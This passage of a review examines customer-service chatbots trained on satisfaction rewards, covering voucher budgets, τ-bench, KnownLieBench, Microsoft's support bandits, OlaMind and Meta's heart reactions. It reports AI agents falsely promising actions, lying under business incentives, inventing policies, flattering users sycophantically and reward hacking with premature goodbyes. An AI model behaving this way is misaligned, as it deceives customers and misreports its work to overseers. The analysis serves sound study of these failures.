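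The team wanted fewer than 30% of conversations to end in a voucher, so it adjusted λ during training:

$$\text{change in }\lambda = a\,e_{\text{now}} + b\,e_{\text{total}} + c\,e_{\text{trend}}.$$

Here *e* is the amount by which the voucher rate exceeds 30%, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The three terms depend on the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change in the excess. The program keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

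With the more difficult mix of customers, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after imitating about 2,000 service conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning | 3.05 | 27.5% |

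In a test with 80 simulated customers and three runs, the trained agent achieved higher customer satisfaction and gave away fewer vouchers than any other agent tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customers in the test, whereas Qwen2.5-32B had simulated them in training, so the agent had not simply learned to please one simulator.

The team removed parts of the reward for a smaller 7-billion-parameter agent to see what each contributed. With the full reward, the agent scored 2.74 for satisfaction and 10.07 out of 12 for logic, and its voucher rate was 30.8%.

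| Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| No voucher penalty | Vouchers rose to 38.8%, satisfaction fell to 2.60 |
| Fixed voucher penalty | Vouchers fell to 24.6%, satisfaction fell to 2.52 |
| Simpler adjustment of the penalty | Vouchers rose to 34.5% |
| No scores for individual turns | Logic fell to 9.56 |
| Only scores for individual turns | Logic rose to 10.21, satisfaction fell to 2.42, vouchers rose to 41.2% |

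The adjustable penalty clearly controlled spending, although the smaller agent slightly exceeded its budget and reached 34.6% with easier customers. The agent without the penalty issued more vouchers, but its customers were slightly less satisfied. This doesn't support the team's claim that such an agent raises satisfaction by issuing vouchers. The satisfaction gap of 0.14 is not much larger than the variation between runs.

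A voucher budget limits how often the agent pays, regardless of which customers deserve compensation. An agent could stay within the budget by refusing customers with good claims, and only the turn scores and the customers' dissatisfaction would discourage this.

A more serious weakness is that the reward does not depend on whether a complaint reaches the restaurant. In one published conversation, a customer complains that a chocolate pudding arrived cold, turns down compensation and just wants the restaurant to know. The agent promises to report it immediately, but in this simulation it can only chat or issue a voucher. The customer still gives three out of five, and the AI judge awards full marks for both communication and logic. The paper presents the conversation as proof that the model is "virtually free of hallucinations". In live service, other software might forward the complaint,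 but that would not change the reward.

### Checking what the agent did

Benchmarks such as τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench avoid this problem by checking the database after the conversation. The agent has to help a simulated customer while following the company's rules. In τ²-bench, the customer can take actions too, so the agent may have to guide them through a step. To pass an airline or retail task, the agent must tell the customer everything they need to know and leave exactly the right entries in the database.

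Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested their food-delivery agents on these tasks without training them on the new subjects.

| Trained agent and task | Told the customer what they needed to know | Database correct | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, retail | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.1% |
| 7B, airline | 82.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 14B, retail | 85.1% | 49.1% | 47.4% |
| 14B, airline | 92.0% | 32.0% | 28.0% |

The larger agent gave airline customers the right information 92% of the time but left the database correct in only 32% of cases. A customer who gets the right information and rates the conversation as soon as it ends may have no reason to suspect that the database is wrong. These agents use Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so their scores do not show what the best current agents can do.

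Compared with imitating service conversations, reinforcement learning raised the larger agent's pass rate by 3.5 percentage points in retail, 8 in airline and 4.4 in telecom. The airline scores all differ by multiples of two points, which would fit a set of 50 tasks, so the 8-point gain may be only four more tasks. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that any training on satisfaction makes a chatbot less accurate. The team did not use τ²-bench to test an agent trained on satisfaction alone, so the gains may come from the turn scores.

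Researchers have since adapted this kind of test to look for lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a set of 112 cases from eight kinds of customer service, including airline refunds, billing disputes and debt collection. In 64 of them, the customer is entitled to what they ask for. The agent first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it talks to the customer with private instructions that give it a business reason to refuse. Any false claim it makes can't then be due to not knowing the rule.

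The test covered eighteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With only the business incentive, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of service. Explicit instructions to lie made most of the models much more deceptive. Each model had at most 64 relevant cases for each combination of instructions and customer trust, so one lie changes the rate by about 1.6 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

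The researchers also used KnownLieBench for training. Rewarding honesty significantly reduced deception, and none of the rewards that favoured the company's interests significantly increased it. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Williams and colleagues, because the incentives differ. In KnownLieBench, a customer who is owed a refund will be pleased to hear the truth and can look up the policy if the agent lies, whereas Williams and colleagues' traveller with the failed booking dislikes the truth and can't check the tool. KnownLieBench is therefore good evidence that a business incentive doesn't always teach a model to lie, but it leaves open what happens when customers themselves reward the lie.

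### Customers with different preferences

Using a single reward for all customers favours what most of them like. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) studied this in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,300 emotional-support conversations between real people. The people seeking help gave a rating for every two messages they received. The researchers assigned them to the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars. The other 18.6% of conversations formed the minority.

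In the majority group, 94% of emotional responses, such as reassurance, got a high rating, compared with 91% of practical ones, such as suggestions. In the minority group, the figures were 44% and 33%. A model trained on both groups together would learn a modest preference for emotional responses and could fail to learn how much more they mattered to the minority.

Fu and colleagues trained two models and assigned each person to whichever model better predicted their conversations. They retrained each model on its own group and repeated the process. They then used reinforcement learning to train a third model, with the first two as reference points and a reward of +1 for predicting a rating exactly and −1 otherwise. This improved the predictions, especially for underrepresented users. The trained model only predicts ratings, so the study doesn't establish that a chatbot would serve these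 users better.

The definition of the minority is also a problem, because low ratings can come from unusual tastes or from bad support. A company that copied the method might mistake customers its chatbot has failed for customers who are hard to please. A chatbot that recognises different preferences could also recognise who is easy to fool. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about personalisation, which rewards a chatbot for behaving differently with different people.

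### Would real customers react the same way?

A simulated traveller rates the chatbot straight away, but a real one may later notice that no confirmation email has arrived. Suppose customers give 8 out of 10 for a false claim of success and 4 for an honest report of the error, but change the 8 to a 1 if they discover the lie. Lying then earns a higher average rating unless more than 57% of customers discover the lie and change their rating. The booking experiment cannot show how many real customers would do this. KnownLieBench simulates customers with high, medium and low trust, who check the agent's claims to different degrees, but the researchers chose those levels.

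Simulated customers also give feedback far more reliably than real ones, who decide for themselves whether to respond. Williams and colleagues wanted their simulated customers to press thumbs up or down only occasionally, as people do, but the language models followed this instruction badly. The team therefore had the simulator rate every reply and kept only the highest and lowest ratings.

A language model may not rate replies the way a real customer would. Williams and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini for the conversations about risky choices because Llama's simulated users were not realistic enough. Meituan used a different simulator for testing, which is a useful check, but two language models can both give high ratings to long, polite apologies that would irritate a real customer.

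Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were judging answers for research, whereas a customer has money at stake and more reason to check. A company could test its own simulator by having it rate past conversations in which a booking failed, then comparing its ratings with the customers' ratings and with how many of those customers came back.

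## Live experiments on support systems

In a live experiment, researchers can observe whether real customers choose to answer a survey, ask for a person or give up, which they would have to assume in a simulation. However, they usually cannot check whether the chatbot solved a customer's problem, because the researchers did not set it.

### Two forerunners

Walker trained ELVIS, the system that read people their email over the telephone, on the satisfaction formula she had fitted to its callers' ratings. During the 219 training calls, ELVIS chose at random whether to lead callers step by step or let them take the initiative. It also chose at random among three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of reading out messages. The formula gave each finished call a score, and the training program worked backwards from that score to value the earlier choices:

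$$U(a, S_i) = \sum_j M^a_{ij}\,\max_{a'} U(a', S_j).$$

*U*(*a*, *Sᵢ*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *Sᵢ*, and *M* is the estimated probability that the action leads to situation *Sⱼ*. An action's value is therefore the average of the best values that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. This method assigns credit to actions across a whole call, which was feasible because ELVIS distinguished only 18 situations.

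The trained policy led callers step by step and began reading the first matching message without asking. Six new callers then made 18 calls to it. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in the training calls. The p-value was 0.047, meaning a difference at least this large would occur in about 5% of such tests if the two versions were equally good.

The result is weaker than it looks. Training calls in which ELVIS led the caller already averaged 28.9, so that choice alone accounts for a third of the gain. The 18 calls also came from only six people, so they are not independent. Callers interrupted the trained system about twice as often (7.8 times a call, compared with 3.7), even though the formula penalises interruptions. Walker points out that rewarding task completion would have shown no difference between the strategies, because callers could complete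 the tasks with any of them.

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), Su, Gašić and colleagues let a telephone system for finding restaurants in Cambridge learn while people were using it. They paid callers to carry out set tasks and asked them whether they had found all the information they were looking for. The system earned 20 points for a successful call and 0 for a failed one, and in both cases lost one point for every turn.

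One system learned a reward model alongside its policy. After an initial period, it asked callers for feedback only when the reward model put the probability of success between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used the model's prediction. The model also allowed for careless ratings. Between the 500th and the 850th call, 90.9% of callers reported success, compared with 87.1% for a system trained on every caller's raw answer, a statistically significant difference. The system with the reward model had asked for feedback only about 150 times.

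When the reward model judged calls by itself, however, it identified only 52% of those that callers rated as failures and rewarded the rest as successes. Callers also sometimes rated failed calls as successes. In one published example, a caller reported success without having asked for the address that the task required. Su and colleagues also trained a system only on calls where the caller's verdict matched the assigned task, and it took about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones. They could check this only because they had set the tasks.

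### Microsoft's two tasks

The most detailed public account of training a support chatbot on customers' answers comes from Microsoft. Karampatziakis and colleagues described the early work in 2019, and Sajeev and colleagues published the test results in 2021. The bot chose among articles and troubleshooting dialogues that people had written in advance, so it could learn to show the wrong article but not to invent a refund, as a chatbot that writes its own replies could.

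Its first task was to recommend topics. When a Windows 10 user clicked "Get help" on a settings page, such as the one for printers, the bot suggested up to six topics before the user had typed anything. There were about 200 of these pages and 3,000 possible solutions. Editors had picked the original suggestions by hand, and most pages had the same six.

The second task, intent disambiguation, began when a customer typed a question. The policy could take one of four actions:

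- open a solution immediately;
- ask a yes/no question to confirm what the customer meant;
- offer a menu of two to four topics and "None of the above";
- give up and ask the customer to rephrase.

In both tasks, the policy ranked "none of these" along with the topics and left any topics ranked below it off the menu. If it ranked "none of these" third, the customer saw two topics. For recommendations, a customer chose "none of these" by ignoring the menu and typing a question.

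#### Learning which topics to recommend

For each settings page, the program kept two sets of counts. One recorded how often customers who saw a topic clicked it, and the other how often those who then answered the survey said "yes". Thompson sampling drew a plausible rate from each. The first version multiplied the two draws to get a topic's score:

$$Q = P(\text{click}) \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{click}).$$

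The program used a moving window of recent data, so topics that stopped working would eventually disappear. Once a day it also looked for topics that customers had reached by typing a question and had rated well, and added the best to that page's candidates. As a precaution, it compared its own menu with the editors' menu and showed the customer the one with the higher total score.

#### Learning what a typed question means

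Customers phrase questions in too many ways for a program to keep separate counts for each one. Sajeev and colleagues instead used a neural-linear bandit. They trained a neural network to predict the survey reward (+1 for "yes", −1 for "no") from the question, the topic's title and facts such as the website the customer had come from. Removing the network's last layer left 2,048 numbers, φ(*x*, *a*), describing each pairing of a question *x* with a topic *a*. A linear formula then predicted the reward:

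$$\hat r(x,a) = \hat w^{\top}\phi(x,a).$$

The program also needed to know how much experience lay behind a prediction. It estimated this with

$$b(a) = \frac{1}{\phi(x,a)^{\top}B^{-1}\phi(x,a)}, \qquad B=\sum_i \phi(x_i,a_i)\,\phi(x_i,a_i)^{\top},$$

where *B* summarises the pairings in the training data. In effect, *b* counts how many times the bot has tried something similar. If *g*(*a*) is the gap between a topic's predicted reward and the best topic's, the bot selects the topic with a probability proportional to

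$$e^{-2\,b(a)\,g(a)^2}.$$

Suppose the best topic has a predicted reward of 0.4 and the only other topic has 0.2. If *b* is 5 for the other topic, its weight is 0.67 against 1 for the best topic, and the bot picks it 40% of the time. If *b* is 100, its weight is 0.0003 and the bot almost never picks it. The formula also gives the exact probabilities needed for off-policy evaluation.

### Four measures

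Microsoft's product team tracked four measures, each calculated per session.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problem resolution rate | Sessions with a "yes", as a share of sessions with any survey answer | Customers who don't answer are missing |
| Escalation rate | Sessions that end with a transfer to a human | A transfer may be the right outcome |
| Self-help success | Sessions in which the bot gave an answer and the customer neither escalated nor indicated that it was not useful | Customers who gave up silently count as successes |
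| Engagement | Sessions in which the customer sends at least one message after the greeting | Activity need not mean help |

Self-help success resembles Intercom's resolution count, which also includes customers who left without saying anything. The training program learned mainly from the survey, and the team expected self-help success and engagement to rise along with survey scores.

The team compared each new policy with an existing one in A/B tests. The table gives the relative change in each measure, followed by the p-value and the sample size.

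| New policy | Problem resolution rate | Escalation rate | Self-help success | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second recommender, before launch | +1.13% (0.24; 36,000) | −1.73% (0.37; 193,000) | +2.93% (<10⁻¹⁰; 193,000) | +2.13% (<10⁻¹⁰; 272,000) |
| Second recommender, after launch | +2.36% (5×10⁻⁵; 104,000) | −4.09% (2×10⁻⁶; 549,000) | +4.70% (<10⁻¹⁰; 549,000) | +4.54% (<10⁻¹⁰; 766,000) |
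| Neural-linear bandit | +12.45% (<10⁻¹⁰; 94,000) | −1.12% (0.06; 473,000) | +0.49% (0.03; 473,000) | +0.07% (0.54; 632,000) |
| Same, with escalation in the reward | +4.66% (<10⁻¹⁰; 42,000) | −2.29% (0.016; 263,000) | −1.72% (6×10⁻⁷; 263,000) | −0.01% (0.93; 363,000) |
| Same, with hourly retraining | +1.48% (0.03; 90,000) | −0.5% (0.44; 590,000) | −0.0014% (0.15; 590,000) | +0.13% (0.19; 795,000) |

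Microsoft did not publish the rates themselves. If the problem resolution rate was 40% before the neural-linear bandit, a relative rise of 12.45% would take it to about 45%. The sample sizes also suggest that few customers answered the survey. In the first two columns, the problem resolution rate is based on only 15 to 20% as many sessions as the escalation rate.

### The recommender that got worse after launch

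The first recommender is not in the table because the team gave no figures for it. In an A/B test against the editors' menus, it raised self-help success and engagement. The team then launched it for all customers but kept a small share of traffic on the old menus.

This holdback test showed that the problem resolution rate fell below that of the old menus over time, while the gains in self-help success and engagement shrank. Without the test, the team might have blamed the decline on a bad Windows update or a change in customers' questions, but these would affect both groups, so they cannot easily explain a growing gap between them.

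Sajeev and colleagues did not establish why the recommender got worse, but the scoring formula is a plausible cause. Suppose 30% of customers who see topic A click it and 40% of those say it solved their problem, while 10% click topic B and 80% of those say it did. A then scores 0.12 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first even though most customers who click it don't say it solved their problem.

The formula is defensible. If everyone who clicks answers the survey, A produces 12 "yes" and 18 "no" answers per 100 customers, while B produces 8 and 2, so A helps more people directly. But the problem resolution rate is 40% for A and 80% for B, and customers who ignore the menu can still get help by typing a question. The recommender was maximising something different from the resolution rate, which the team used to judge it.

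The second recommender gave each page an adjustable weight λ for clicks:

$$\log Q = \lambda \log Q_{\text{click}} + (1-\lambda)\log Q_{\text{survey}}.$$

The program lowered λ once a page had enough survey answers. In the example, B overtakes A when λ falls below about 0.39. The program could still rely on the more plentiful clicks for pages with few answers.

Before launch, the second recommender again raised self-help success and engagement. The team reported no drop in the problem resolution rate, but a p-value of 0.24 does not rule one out. By a standard calculation, the true change could have been between about −0.8% and +3%. The test therefore did not provide much more protection against a repeat of the first failure.

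The team launched this second recommender with another holdback test. After several weeks, the problem resolution rate was 2.36% higher than under the old menus and escalations were 4.09% lower, both with very small p-values.

A holdback test takes longer to give a precise result because one group is small. If 5% of 100,000 survey answers come from customers on the old policy, the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide as with an even split. The test is also limited to outcomes the company measures.

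### More "yes" answers and more escalations

The 12.45% rise is Microsoft's largest gain, and with 94,000 sessions it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline was a neural network that used the same inputs and an older training method. Self-help success rose by only 0.49% in that test. That measure usually counts a customer who leaves quietly as a success, whether the article was right or wrong, so it can miss much of the difference between a good menu and a bad one.

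Another test compared the new policy with the bot's original hand-written rules. The new policy had a better problem resolution rate, but the rules led to fewer escalations. Sajeev and colleagues gave no figures. They suggested that the new policy could recognise when none of the topics fitted, so it more often showed no result and customers asked for a person.

That may be better service, but it complicates the survey result. The bot asks its survey question after a final answer, so a session in which it gives up may never reach the survey. Suppose 1,000 customers use the bot and all answer the survey when asked. Of these, 800 ask clear questions and the bot solves 60% of their problems, while 200 ask unclear ones and it solves 10%. If the bot always gives a final answer under the old rules, 500 customers say "yes" and the rate is 50%. If it gives up on 100 of the unclear questions under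 the new policy, only 490 say "yes", but the rate rises to 54% because 100 sessions that were likely to fail are no longer counted.

Those 100 customers may well be happier with a human than with an irrelevant article, but the problem resolution rate would have risen without the bot solving any more problems. This effect is less likely to explain the 12.45% gain, because escalations did not rise in that test.

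The team then trained a version whose reward included escalation as well as the survey. The problem resolution rate rose by 4.66% and escalations fell by 2.29%, but self-help success also fell, by 1.72%. Sajeev and colleagues noted this drop but did not explain it. Fewer escalations should by themselves raise self-help success. The drop probably occurred because more sessions ended before the bot had given an answer, or because more customers said that an answer had not helped, even though "yes" answers grew faster than "no" answers.

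A company that trained or billed by assumed resolutions would have judged this version worse, while one that relied on surveys and escalations would have launched it. Neither could be sure it was right, because a customer who left before getting an answer might have found it elsewhere or given up. Microsoft's team planned to pursue this form of training.

The hourly retraining result is the least certain of the published gains. The team checked four measures in each of several tests, so a p-value of 0.03 could easily arise by chance. The retrained version also explored more than the comparison version, so the test cannot separate the effect of fresh data from that of extra exploration.

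### Safeguards

In the bot's original design, hand-written rules could bypass the learned policy or overrule its choice. This limited what the policy could improve and corrupted the logs, since the recorded probability of an action no longer matched the actual probability that the bot would choose it. Karampatziakis and colleagues changed the design so that the policy handled every request but could choose only from actions that a separate set of business rules allowed.

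Few of the old rules remained as business rules. Customers who asked for a human still had to get one, but the preference for troubleshooting dialogues over articles was dropped. That preference had been a developer's guess, and it failed for problems that only an article covered.

This rule matters more once escalations lower the reward. A policy trained on that reward receives more of it when a customer doesn't ask for a person. The rule prevents the policy from refusing a customer who does ask, but it could still learn to keep customers going through more menus until they give up.

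The second safeguard was regularisation, the penalty for departing from the old policy. In a chatbot that updates itself, this penalty can keep successive versions from differing wildly. To limit newly permitted actions in a similar way, Karampatziakis and colleagues suggested capping how often the bot could use them until it had collected data.

They also advised teams to introduce self-updating policies in stages. A team should first test a fixed policy against the existing one. If that goes well, it should test a version that updates itself, training it only on the customers assigned to it to match the conditions it will face after launch. The new version should serve everyone only after this second test.

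Microsoft's team followed this order for disambiguation, testing a fixed policy long before it introduced hourly retraining. It let the recommender update itself starting with the first A/B test, without formal offline evaluation, and this was the component whose results declined. The slower procedure is meant to catch this kind of failure, though one case does not prove that skipping it caused the decline.

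Karampatziakis and colleagues report that any effect of careful exploration on their business measures was indistinguishable from ordinary statistical fluctuation. This is reassuring about the average customer, but it is weaker evidence about the few who received an unusual suggestion for an urgent problem.

### What Microsoft did not measure

Sajeev and colleagues counted a returning customer as a new one, so the same unsolved problem could count as solved twice. Suppose a customer's printer stops working. The bot suggests reinstalling the driver, the printer produces a test page, and she answers "yes". The next morning it fails again, so she opens a new chat, gets the same advice and answers "yes" again. Microsoft's measures would show two successes and a problem resolution rate of 100%, although her printer still doesn't work.

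This may also make the p-values too small if some people contact support often, because their sessions are not independent.

The team did not report checking whether customers' problems were solved, for example by calling back a random sample a week later or having staff read their conversations. Without such a check, the evidence shows only that the trained policies received a higher share of "yes" answers from the minority of customers who responded. The policies probably did so by showing better topics, since a bot limited to prewritten articles has few other ways to please customers. It is unknown how much of the gain lasted after the chat ended.

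### Later trials

More recent experiments have improved on parts of this design. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes A/B tests that assign customers, rather than sessions, to a version, so a returning customer gets the same version each time and researchers can attribute a second contact to that version. The same human agents handled escalations from both groups, so differences between staff could not favour one version.

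*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) shows why the definition of escalation matters. In a live test of a redesigned assistant, the share of replies that routed a customer to a human at the customer's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. Counting only replies would have suggested that the assistant was solving far more problems by itself. The paper sensibly interprets the change as a drop in replies about escalation, because the rise in problems that customers solved without staff was not statistically significant.

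#### Rewards from AI judges

Researchers at ByteDance trained a customer-service model called OlaMind with scores from AI judges and then tested it on customers. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* reports that, compared with the existing system, sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 28.92% in community support and transfers to humans fell by 6.08% (14,100 sessions, p = 0.004). In livestream support, resolved sessions rose by 18.42% and transfers fell by 7.12% (8,800 sessions, p = 0.006).

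An earlier version of OlaMind, trained by imitation without reinforcement learning, raised resolved sessions by only 11.79% and 8.10%. This suggests that reinforcement learning helped, but the team compared each version with the existing system rather than directly with the other, and the tests differed in size.

The team first trained the model for service quality alone, with no penalty for invented facts. This version got the highest score for dialogue quality on the team's benchmark, 4.25 out of 5, but 38.1% of its answers in the hallucination test contained invented facts. When a user asked about a missing section of an app, its answer included a false "system policy" and an assurance that a risky workaround would succeed. After a second stage of training with penalties for risk and hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 19.7% and dialogue quality fell to 4.03.

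ByteDance's live results are for the second version, so they do not show how customers would have rated the first. The hallucination rate in daily checks after launch was reported only as "under 10%", a rate that could still affect many customers.

#### Checking claims instead of asking customers

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built a reward that customers could not influence at all. Their agent answers questions about a referral programme, such as when a bonus will arrive. The core of its reward is

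$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c),$$

where *p* is the share of the agent's factual claims that the evidence it retrieved supports. The other term, *c*, measures how much it covers of what human staff had told the customer, counting only claims that a program could verify and adjusting for whether the reply meets the customer's need. An answer with no unsupported claims that covers half the material scores 0.65. One that covers everything but supports only half its claims scores 0.5. The full reward adds a bonus for retrieving relevant material and reduces the score for breaking rules or running too long.

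In an eight-day test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the share closed without a human rose from 63.3% with the old scripted bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, against 25.9% of the old bot's. Together, these figures are much better evidence of improved service than a higher closure rate or survey score alone. The closure rate could also rise because more customers gave up, and those who gave up for good would not appear in the repeat contacts.

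The new agent also came with revised help documents and better access to customer records, so this test cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed. An earlier nine-day trial with 19,118 customers provides better evidence because it included two agents built on the same language model, one trained by imitation and one with the final reward. The agent trained with the reward closed 84.4% of conversations without a human, compared with 82.2% for the imitation-trained agent. The benefit was clearer in accuracy, as reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations, compared with 3.1% for the imitation-trained agent.

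The same trial included an agent whose reward favoured answers that followed human staff's templates. An AI judge calibrated against people's preferences rated this agent's answers better in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, this agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, nearly six percentage points fewer than the agent the judge had ranked lower.

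## Live training of general assistants on user reactions

Very little published work covers support chatbots that write their own replies and learn from how customers react to them, and Intercom's account of training Apex gives few details. Microsoft's bot learned from customers' answers but could only choose among articles that people had written, while ByteDance's model wrote its own replies but learned from AI judges. Developers of general assistants and coding tools have published much more about training on user reactions, including some of their failures.

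### Rewarding a chatbot for getting a reply

BlenderBot was a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public for casual conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages to test whether a chatbot could improve without anyone rating it. They labelled each message good or bad according to what the user did next. One rule counted a message as good if the user replied at all, another if the reply had at least 20 words, and a third if the reply had at least five words and a separate program classified it as joyful.

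For each rule, a classifier learned to predict the label from the conversation so far and then picked the best of 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot, whose own model stayed unchanged.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's original ones. The second column shows the percentage who preferred the selected reply minus the percentage who preferred the original.

| Signal | Net preference | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Replies seeking information |
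|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any user reply did not improve the conversation, and it made BlenderBot more provocative, possibly because annoyed users are likely to answer back. Selecting for long replies produced the messages people liked best, but it also made unfriendly messages more common. Selecting for joyful replies did nearly as well and halved the share of controversial messages.

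The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 replies per version. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is only seven more replies. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with experts only a little more than 90% of the time. The drop in controversial replies, from 34 to 17, is less likely to be due to chance.

In customer service, the same events can mean the opposite of what they mean in casual chat. A BlenderBot user who leaves is probably bored, but Intercom counts it as a resolution when a customer leaves after an answer. A support chatbot would drag conversations out if it learned to get replies, and might drive customers away if it learned to get silence. A customer who has just been falsely promised a refund will sound pleased, so joy is also an unreliable signal, though it looks better than replies or silence.

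Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation, but could not train an effective classifier. Predicting whether a support customer will return next week is a harder version of the same problem.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta later trained a much larger model on reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that the team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test for that link, the team compared new users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later.

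Users whose share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team adjusted for how many prompts people had sent on the first day. These figures do not show that more hearts would make anyone stay, because people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

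Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. This reward model scores a reply that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time.

It also predicted the results of earlier live tests. The team took ten versions of the chatbot and scored each one's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to get hearts, so the correlation might not hold for a version trained that way.

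The reward model had two known faults. It gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The team concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style.

In customer-service surveys, as with hearts, people rate a single reply rather than comparing two. To test whether this matters, Meta's team took a public set of paired answers and deleted one from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers. This is encouraging for support companies, although customers who skip surveys are a bigger problem than answers deleted at random.

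### Training for hearts

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no reply was scored for both helpfulness and hearts.

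Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

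The paper's own figures don't support the claim in its introduction that the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness score clearly fell, by 16% at the higher weight, although its scale is arbitrary, so this does not mean 16% fewer useful answers. The rise in safety violations is small and no larger at the higher weight.

The farewells are an example of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. Training therefore made farewells more common. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight repeatedly said goodbye.

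According to the paper, the version with the lower weight showed no visible reward hacking, but its farewells had almost tripled. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the lower-weight version answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, but they did not test this.

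Saying goodbye too early could do more damage in customer service. Suppose a customer writes that her router keeps disconnecting. The chatbot could ask which lights are on, or it could suggest a restart and say goodbye. If she closes the window to try the restart, a company that treats silence as a sign of success will record the problem as resolved, whether or not the restart works.

Customer-service users also prefer chatbots that don't refuse them, and Meta's safety reward would not be enough to correct for this. It would penalise harmful content but not a polite promise of a refund that company policy forbids, so the company would need a separate reward for following its own rules.

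The size of Meta's gain probably does not carry over to customer service. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone can be much of what people want, but it is less useful to someone with a billing error. Meta also chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning, but customers often return to support because their problem hasn't been solved.

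### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

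The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish its weights, but an invented example shows how little it can take. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, then

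$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

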